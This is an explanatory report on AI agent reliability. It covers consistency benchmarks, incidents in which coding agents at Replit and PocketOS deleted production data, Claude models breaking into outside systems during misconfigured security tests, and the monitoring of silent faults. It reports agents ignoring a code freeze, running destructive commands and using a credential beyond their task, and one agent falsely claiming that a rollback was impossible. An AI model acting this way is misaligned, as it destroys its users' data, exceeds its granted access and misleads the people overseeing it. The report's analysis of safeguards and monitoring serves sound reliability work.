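The finding that overall reliability barely changed needs careful interpretation because of how the score is calculated. The score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to rise. Outcome consistency, which matters most to a customer waiting for a refund, makes up only a ninth. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar actions each time, though an agent that checks the date before the order number in one run and after it in another has not made an error.

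Rabanser and colleagues also argue that models will not automatically become reliable as they improve. They agree that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving to harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, accuracy alone does not measure consistency, as the example of the two agents with 50% accuracy shows.

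### How much has improved by late 2026?

More capable models fail less often, and they have become more dependable on tasks they can solve at least some of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved such tasks more often in repeated runs on every benchmark except HealthBench, which covers medical questions. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, but much of the conflict may come from the formula for outcome consistency. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and its successor succeeds in four, outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the successor performs better.

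The improvement still leaves a large gap between what the best models can do and what they do every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming tasks in codebases new to the agents, ran each task five times:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

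Of the tasks it fully solved at least once, GPT-6 Astra solved 42% on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only 19%, although it was slightly more accurate overall. Opus is the better choice for a team that can check several attempts and keep the best one, but a team that needs the first attempt to be right has reason to prefer Astra. The benchmark's headline scores don't show how consistent a model is on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most on individual tasks, but its good and bad runs cancelled out, so its total score was the steadiest from one round to the next.

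*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests elementary skills with single prompts, found that frontier models still make basic errors of perception and procedure, even on very simple tasks.

Results under harsher conditions also cast doubt on the high robustness scores. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on the same tasks with realistic hazards added. The scores of the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. Rabanser and colleagues had warned that their own tests covered only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

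Most of the loss in that experiment came from consistent failures. With hazards added, all 13 models that made four attempts at each task had more tasks that they now failed every time than tasks that they now solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the tasks with hazards, even counting the best of its four attempts. Whether failures on difficult tasks are consistent apparently depends on what makes the tasks difficult, and a hazard that blocks the agent's usual approach may block it every time. Hägele and colleagues' results, by contrast, might suggest that failures on difficult tasks would be mostly inconsistent.

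Hägele and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues agree that greater capability does not automatically make a model consistent, and both found cases in which larger models varied more. But their measures can move in opposite directions. The table shows both scores for a single task with one possible wrong answer:

| Successful runs out of ten | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
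| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Undefined (no errors) | 1 |

When an agent improves from five successes to nine, its error-incoherence and its outcome consistency both rise. Error-incoherence describes the errors that remain, which is useful to someone asking why a model fails, but outcome consistency is closer to what the shop needs to know because it describes all the runs.

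The papers also report different effects of task difficulty. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more on tasks that take longer. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell for others. The two findings are compatible because a model that fails the hardest tasks every time gets a perfect consistency score on them.

Only Rabanser and colleagues measured how much harm the errors would do, and they used a language model to judge violations in a simulated airline. The drop in violations is encouraging, but none of the simulated errors caused real financial loss.

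## What happens when an agent's error reaches real systems?

Outside simulations, agents have deleted data that businesses were using. In the two best-documented cases, both the owner of the data and the company that ran the platform published accounts. These accounts are more reliable than the press coverage, which got some basic facts wrong.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where an AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, a practice known as *vibe coding*. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software company founders, spent nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr. He declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counted eleven such warnings in capital letters.

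The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing enforced it. The agent also had access to the *production database*, which holds a company's live data. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for previews, tests and production. SaaStr had not realised this.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts, which give the dates of events but not the exact times. On July 17 he and the agent rewrote the app's core pages. Then the agent got empty results from the database and, without asking, ran "npm run db:push", a command developers normally use to update a database's structure to match new code. This wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

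When Lemkin asked about the missing data, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the database during the freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking" and rating the damage 95 out of 100. The agent also said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

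Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. It is less clear whether the agent tried to conceal it, as SaaStr alleges. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, so its false answer about the rollback may have been a guess. The claims that the agent faked reports and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people come from Lemkin, whose posts are the main source for The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). It is also unclear how much work Lemkin lost. heise reports about 100 hours, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent before the deletion, and the rollback probably saved much of that work.

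The agent's command was an execution failure by the test in the first section, because an agent that followed its instructions would have left the database alone. Keeping test data and live data in one database was the platform's design failure, and Replit responded by separating the two. It also promised a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans, because a freeze still could not be enforced. On July 20 Lemkin reported that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds.

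### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened over about a day and a half:

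| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24, afternoon | The agent is doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential doesn't match. It tries to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. |
| Nine seconds | A single request deletes the volume, which holds the production database and its backups. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive in public. |
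| Saturday morning | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data. PocketOS is running on a backup that is three months old. |

To delete the volume, the agent needed an *API token*, a kind of password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also gave full access to the company's Railway account. Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

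When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted did not literally cover storage volumes, though its purpose was obvious. Crane called the reply a confession. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and could have produced a plausible explanation whether or not it was true. The deletion request itself is much better evidence of what the agent did.

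If the reply is accurate, the agent's error was a mistake in Reason's sense rather than a slip. The agent sent the request it meant to send, but the plan was bad and rested on a false assumption.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the request and the excessive access but disputed Crane's claim that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens. He said they could restrict a token to one project, or even one environment, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Crane was still partly right, because none of the stored tokens Abdelwahab listed can be restricted by operation, for example to manage web addresses but not delete data.

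They also disagreed about the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database from its copies and said the customer got all its data back. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

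Some reports were less careful. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) incorrectly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, another company's product, and described a 30-hour outage. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for an answer about recovery when he published his post, but his customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their data.

### A deletion that probably involved no AI

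A similar story spread from Sweden in October 2026. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the November premiere to 2027, but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

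TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that she denied an AI agent had acted independently, but pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, wrote that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

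The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again. The claim that AI was responsible rests on anonymous sources. The published summaries don't include the product, task or command involved, or any explanation from an agent. TV4 may want to avoid embarrassing its production company, but its account is the only one that follows an investigation. Unless better evidence appears, this case does not belong on a list of agent failures.

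### Wrong settings or a wrong choice?

An interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in mid-December 2025 led to a dispute about what counts as an AI error. The interruption involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours, citing four unnamed people who knew about it. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds the newspaper's central claim, that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment.

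Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting. Three employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

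Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent made this error, even if a person could have. Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The permissions explain how the environment could be deleted, but not why the agent chose to delete it, if the newspaper's sources are right that it did. Amazon did not say in its public statement whether Kiro had deleted anything, though its unpublished internal report might settle the question. Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to blame the settings, but its description does fit an operational fault, because the engineer had more access than planned. Its main remedy, requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems, would help whichever explanation is right.

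Operator error and poor model judgement combined in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. During security tests, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it should not have relied on what the models said they believed. The models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and one recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted. The break-ins would not have happened without the misconfiguration,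 but fixing it does not make the models less reckless, and they could do harm again when another safeguard fails.

### What decides how much damage an error does

How much harm an agent's bad decision does can depend on the system around the agent. If PocketOS's agent had found a token restricted to the staging environment, Railway would have refused the request to delete production data, and the rental companies would not have noticed the agent's wrong guess.

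Crane concluded from this that written instructions to a model can't be the only layer of safety, and Lemkin's ignored warnings support that conclusion. In the refund example, the model could ignore a line in the system prompt that forbids payments above $100, but it couldn't exceed a limit of $100 per payment set on the payment account itself. The agent could still make many wrong payments of $90.

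Nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in during those nine seconds. When an error happens that fast, either a person has to approve the request beforehand, which helps only if they check it properly, or the system has to delay carrying it out. Railway already had such a delay on its website, where customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route through the API, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and now also delays deleting backups.

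An error also does less damage if it can be reversed and the owner knows that. SaaStr and PocketOS could both recover their data even when they had reason to think it was gone. Lemkin had read the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible, while Crane saw no usable recent backup and restored an old one. A less persistent owner than Lemkin might have given up or written new data over the old.

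Even a full recovery doesn't undo everything. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Backups help only if the fault that destroys the data leaves them intact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that live data and its backup each have a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both are in the same volume, one deletion removes both, and the chance is at least 1 in 100. The backups that Crane could see were in the same volume as the live data, but the data survived in Railway's copies at another site. In the Swedish case the backup had not worked, and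 nobody seems to have discovered this until they needed it.

### What incident counts can show

One well-documented incident proves that a kind of failure is possible and can reveal which safeguard was missing, but it can't show how often agents fail. The failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which one could have happened. If agents wipe 10 databases in a million runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the rate falls by 80% even though the count doubles.

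Public incident lists rarely include the total number of runs. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists Replit as incident 1152 and PocketOS as incident 1469. The 316 numbers between them cover AI incidents of every kind, and the list depends on what people notice and submit. Lemkin and Crane both described their losses to large audiences, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The AWS interruption became widely known only because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Many other companies presumably restore a backup without telling anyone.

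Incident lists can also contain errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss". That was true when Crane wrote his post but became misleading after the data recovery. Anyone who added the Swedish series to such a list after the first headlines would have counted an agent failure that the broadcaster's investigation did not confirm.

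Anthropic's assessment is unusual because it includes totals. But the resulting rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| Events | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the widest search | 1 in 120 million |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged for signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 3 incidents disclosed in July | 141,000 transcripts of security tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
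| 6 test runs in those 3 incidents | The same 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |

These rates don't measure how likely a model is to do harm once a fault has put it in such a situation. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The number of incidents was also uncertain, even though Anthropic had its own records. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so the fourth incident was found later.

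Lists of cases compiled by people with a stake can still be useful as leads. Crane, who was angry with Cursor, listed several earlier complaints about it. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the software meant to enforce the restriction. If so, the harness had an operational fault, and a better model might not have prevented the harm. Vanlightly, writing about how to repair the damage from such errors, describes another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

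Incident counts from companies that sell agents, or products that protect against them, also need checking, because the first group gains from defining an incident narrowly and the second from defining it broadly. The companies that operate the agents are also best placed to know how many runs ended without harm.

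## Why do operational faults go unnoticed?

On July 9, 2025, OpenAI's engineers deployed a faulty code change to a group of computers that assigned work to other machines. These computers mainly managed low-priority jobs, but also some of the servers that answered users. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, requests to one of its smaller models failed more often than usual for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had a high error rate for about 35. OpenAI rolled the change back, and the incident ended after 55 minutes. The following month, Anthropic had a routing error that made answers worse but produced no error messages, and it lasted for weeks.

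When a request fails, the server normally returns an error code, so a program can count the failures and alert an engineer. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents from three months of running language models at Microsoft. Automatic alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before any customer reported a problem. But all 156 incidents came with an error code. Either faults that only made answers worse did no serious harm in those three months or, more likely, nobody recorded them as incidents.

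Silent faults are common in the software that serves models. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 errors from public bug reports for vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs. All of them worsened the output without any warning. Among the 70 that developers had already resolved, the most common symptom, in about 44% of cases, was a drop in accuracy on standard tests while the text still looked normal.

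### How a rare fault disappears in an average

Suppose a model normally gets 70% of requests right, and a fault lowers this to 50% for the requests it affects. Suppose also that the fault affects 0.8% of requests at the start and 16% in its worst hour, as Anthropic's routing error did.

If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls to 0.992 × 70% + 0.008 × 50% = 69.84%. An engineer who compares requests from before and after the fault began has to detect a drop of 0.16 percentage points. A standard formula gives the number of requests, n, that each group needs:

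n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy before the fault and p₂ the accuracy after it. Setting z₁ to 1.960 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives the engineer 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning studies, lists both values. For the rare fault, the top of the fraction is 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2106), or about 3.30. Dividing by 0.0016² gives about 1.3 million:

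| Requests the fault affects | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of traffic | 70% | 69.84% | About 1.3 million |
| 16% of traffic | 70% | 66.8% | About 3,300 |
| All (affected servers measured alone) | 70% | 50% | About 90 |

The number rises so steeply because the formula divides by the square of the drop. A drop one-twentieth the size needs about 400 times as many requests.

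The last row is about a *slice*, a part of the traffic that engineers measure separately, such as the requests to one type of server. The affected servers receive 0.8% of traffic, so they handle 90 requests out of about 11,250. Those 90 are enough to detect the fault, but only for someone who sorts the requests by server and knows which answers were right.

An engineer who doesn't know where to look might run 200 comparisons a day to cover every server type, region and product version. At the 5% significance level, about 10 of them would be false alarms when nothing is wrong. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes monitoring as one of 11 layers of an AI system that can fail. One of the failures it lists is alert fatigue, when people get so many alerts that they stop reacting.

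A large service receives 1.3 million requests quickly, but that many requests is enough only if the two groups are equally difficult, as the formula assumes. Suppose 20% of the requests are hard and the model gets half of those right, along with 75% of the rest, which gives the same 70% overall. If the share of hard requests rises to 20.64%, accuracy falls by 0.16 points without any fault, and collecting more requests would only make the engineer more certain of the drop.

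Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the old and new versions the same test questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) recommends comparing the results on each question instead of the total scores. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help detect a decline. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 questions. If neither is better, the old version should be right on about 50 of them, and the chance that it is right on 65 or more is only about 0.2%. With this method, the researchers could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline.

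The method still needs many questions when a fault is rare. Kübler and colleagues say that a model and a faster version of it typically disagree on about 10% of questions. At that rate, detecting the 0.16-point drop with the same power would take roughly 300,000 questions, each answered by both versions. A test of 1,000 questions could reliably detect only drops of about 3 points or more.

### Nobody knows the right answer

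Measuring accuracy on live requests requires knowing which answers are right, but the server records a completed request whether the refund assistant approves a claim correctly or by mistake. The shop may learn of a wrong refusal when the customer appeals, perhaps weeks later. It may never learn of a wrong approval, because a customer who was overpaid has little reason to report it.

A wrong answer can also look much like a right one. Gu and colleagues describe a vLLM bug that lowered the score of Google's model Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out the cost of a sandwich order. It correctly priced the sandwiches at $15, the chips at $3 and the cookies at $2, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding that vLLM was misusing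 a feature that limits how much of the preceding text parts of the model can use.

The developers could eventually find the cause because another program could run the same model correctly. In about half of the resolved cases that Gu and colleagues studied, developers compared the faulty program with a different one. This comparison is difficult because a fast serving program splits up the calculation differently from a simple one, so the developer has to work out which intermediate results should match. Even then, the results won't match exactly. About 19% of the silent errors came purely from rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic.

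Rounding can also make a working system look faulty. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy varied by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent. A developer who sees a difference of this size has to find out whether it is a fault before looking for the cause.

### Systems that work around the damage

When an AI system recovers from a mistake, the user benefits, but the recovery removes evidence of the fault. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped hide the 2025 bugs, and in 2026 Claude Code kept working while it lost the record of its own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues found that agents also complete some long tasks despite a mistake, and a monitor that records only whether the agent finished would count those runs as normal.

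Ordinary software can hide a problem in the same way. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer called johnzfitch, describes a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex that first reached users on October 1, 2025. As a security measure, the change made Codex remove certain settings when it started, before most of its logging had begun. Some users' programs needed these settings to find the fast mathematical software installed on their machines. Without them, many of the programs switched to slower substitutes instead of crashing. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

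Users with such set-ups saw only that Codex was slow. OpenAI finished investigating complaints about Codex that month and did not report the problem. The developer reported it on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. This is the developer's own account, though it quotes release notes in which OpenAI thanks johnzfitch for the investigation. This was arguably a design failure, because OpenAI removed the settings on purpose. But like many operational faults, it stayed hidden because the programs still gave a result.

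### Complaints that look like ordinary variation

Users may notice what automatic checks miss, but a rare fault hardly changes the number of complaints. Suppose users complain about one in ten wrong answers and never about a right one. When 30% of answers are wrong, 3% of all answers draw a complaint. The fault that affects 0.8% of traffic raises this to 3.016%, an increase of one complaint per 6,250 answers. A new feature or a busy week could easily change the number of complaints by more.

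An operational fault may badly affect only a few users, who may complain loudly while others truthfully reply that everything works. The company's own staff can be among those who notice nothing wrong. Tibo wrote that when the Codex team began its October 2025 investigation, it saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of the product or in its main metrics. The team then found several small faults.

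The timing of complaints can also mislead. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints about Claude on April 14, nine days before Anthropic explained them. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes it later blamed was active in the current version of Claude Code that day. The company had already fixed the first two and would introduce the third two days later. Users were probably still describing what they had seen in March and early April, and some may not have installed the update. An engineer who looked only at that week's changes would have missed the cause.

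### Privacy and divided knowledge

Even when a complaint is justified, privacy rules may prevent the company's engineers from reading the conversation, as often happened at Anthropic in 2025. Removing the user's name does not fully solve this, because the times and details of their activity can still identify them. Summaries of many conversations protect privacy better, but an engineer usually needs the exact request to reproduce a fault.

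Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe this conflict and many other obstacles. They wrote the report, numbered AI 800-4, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and its staff also reviewed 87 papers. The report puts attendance at over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by topic, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties:

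| Category | Question | Examples of difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable correct answers; no agreed baseline; *drift*, a gradual change in inputs or behaviour, is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Records scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Users ignore requests for feedback, or only unhappy users respond |
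| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone monitors it |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects of freely downloadable models are hard to trace |

Other barriers apply to every category. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and companies under competitive pressure have little reason to publish their problems. Participants also said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong.

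Several companies may each have only part of the information needed to recognise a fault. In the refund example, the model's developer knows how it performed in testing, the cloud company that hosts it knows which server handled each request, and the shop knows which customers were owed money. The shop would have to match its list of wrong refunds with the host's server records to make the comparison that needs only about 90 requests per group. Rao and colleagues point out that the law may forbid sharing records that contain personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

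Operational monitoring made up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the papers than most other categories did. The team counted what people discussed rather than what went wrong, so this doesn't show that operational faults are rare. The team's literature search also ended in June 2025, before Anthropic published either of its postmortems.

Dividing monitoring into categories could make silent faults easier to miss. NIST puts server health under operational monitoring and whether the system still does its job under functionality. A misrouted request has an operational cause, but its symptom falls under functionality. If different teams handle the two, one may see servers responding on time while the other sees a slight drop in quality and has no reason to suspect the servers.

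### How detectable are different kinds of failure?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines its title term as a failure during which every measurement in use looks the same as it would if the system were healthy. The blindness is *incidental* if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, and *structural* if no available signal could reveal the failure. The blindness in Anthropic's routing error was probably incidental, because quality checks on each type of server could have exposed the error.

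Bajaj sorts failures into six classes and rates how easily people detect them. "Immediate" means an alert goes off within minutes. "Delayed" means someone finds the failure within hours or days. "Silent" means people find it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically after weeks or months. The rating therefore depends on how people discovered the failure, not on whether it produced an error message.

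| Class | What fails | Rating | Documented incidents | Of these, silent | Composite incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The model's output changes without the deployer's knowledge | Silent to delayed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | The serving stack | Immediate to delayed | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Integration | Prompts, data retrieval and tools around the model | Delayed to silent | 10 | 4 | 3 |
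| Evaluation | The tests and monitoring | Silent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety and compliance | Protection against harmful or unlawful output | Delayed to silent | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Operational | Procedures, alerts and lines of responsibility | Delayed | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Bajaj based the table on 50 incidents, of which 36 come from public records such as court documents, regulators' filings and company postmortems. Bajaj assembled the other 14 (28%) as composites from anonymised patterns of failure at companies. The main finding, that 19 of the 36 documented incidents (53%) were silent, excludes these composites. But all six operational cases are composites, so no documented incident supports the rating for that class. The paper's abstract also describes operational failures as 100% silent, while the table rates them as delayed. Bajaj may have confused them in the abstract with evaluation failures, which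 the paper elsewhere describes as undetectable by definition.

The 53% covers only incidents that reached courts and regulators, so it doesn't measure the share of all AI faults that go unnoticed. Incidents get that far because they did serious harm and somebody eventually traced it, so the list excludes any fault that nobody discovered. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

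The rating for infrastructure failures is too optimistic. Bajaj writes, based on four documented incidents, that ordinary monitoring of error rates is enough to detect them promptly. But the class explicitly includes requests that go to the wrong model, and error rates did not reveal a similar fault at Anthropic in August 2025. Most of the bugs that Gu and colleagues collected were also in the serving stack, and by definition none of them produced an error message.

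## Why do human and AI supervisors miss faults?

When a fault raises no error message, a developer may have to rely on a person or another AI model to notice it. The shop could ask an employee to check every refund before the money goes out. But if the assistant is right 99 times out of 100, the employee will spend nearly the whole day approving correct refunds, and may well approve the wrong one too.

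### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in factories and power plants. She observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

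Taking over a plant is hard for an operator who no longer runs it by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. They also know too little about its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

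Human supervisors also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

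An operator who stays alert may still be unable to judge what the computer does. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" when a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than people. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Later research distinguishes two other ways supervision fails. *Complacency* means checking a system too little because it usually works, as when an employee stops opening the refund claims after a month of correct decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it, as when an employee sees that a receipt is too old but approves the claim because the assistant recommended it.

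### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera in the cabin, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

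| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle driving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
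| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle riding along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; collision imminent; holds back braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

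The software had detected the woman early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

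The software reported no failures during the trip and seems to have worked as Uber designed it, so by the test in the first section this part of the accident was a design failure. Uber planned for the operator to intervene in such situations. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She deliberately broke Uber's rules, but the investigators also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, which gets worse when a system rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000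 times.

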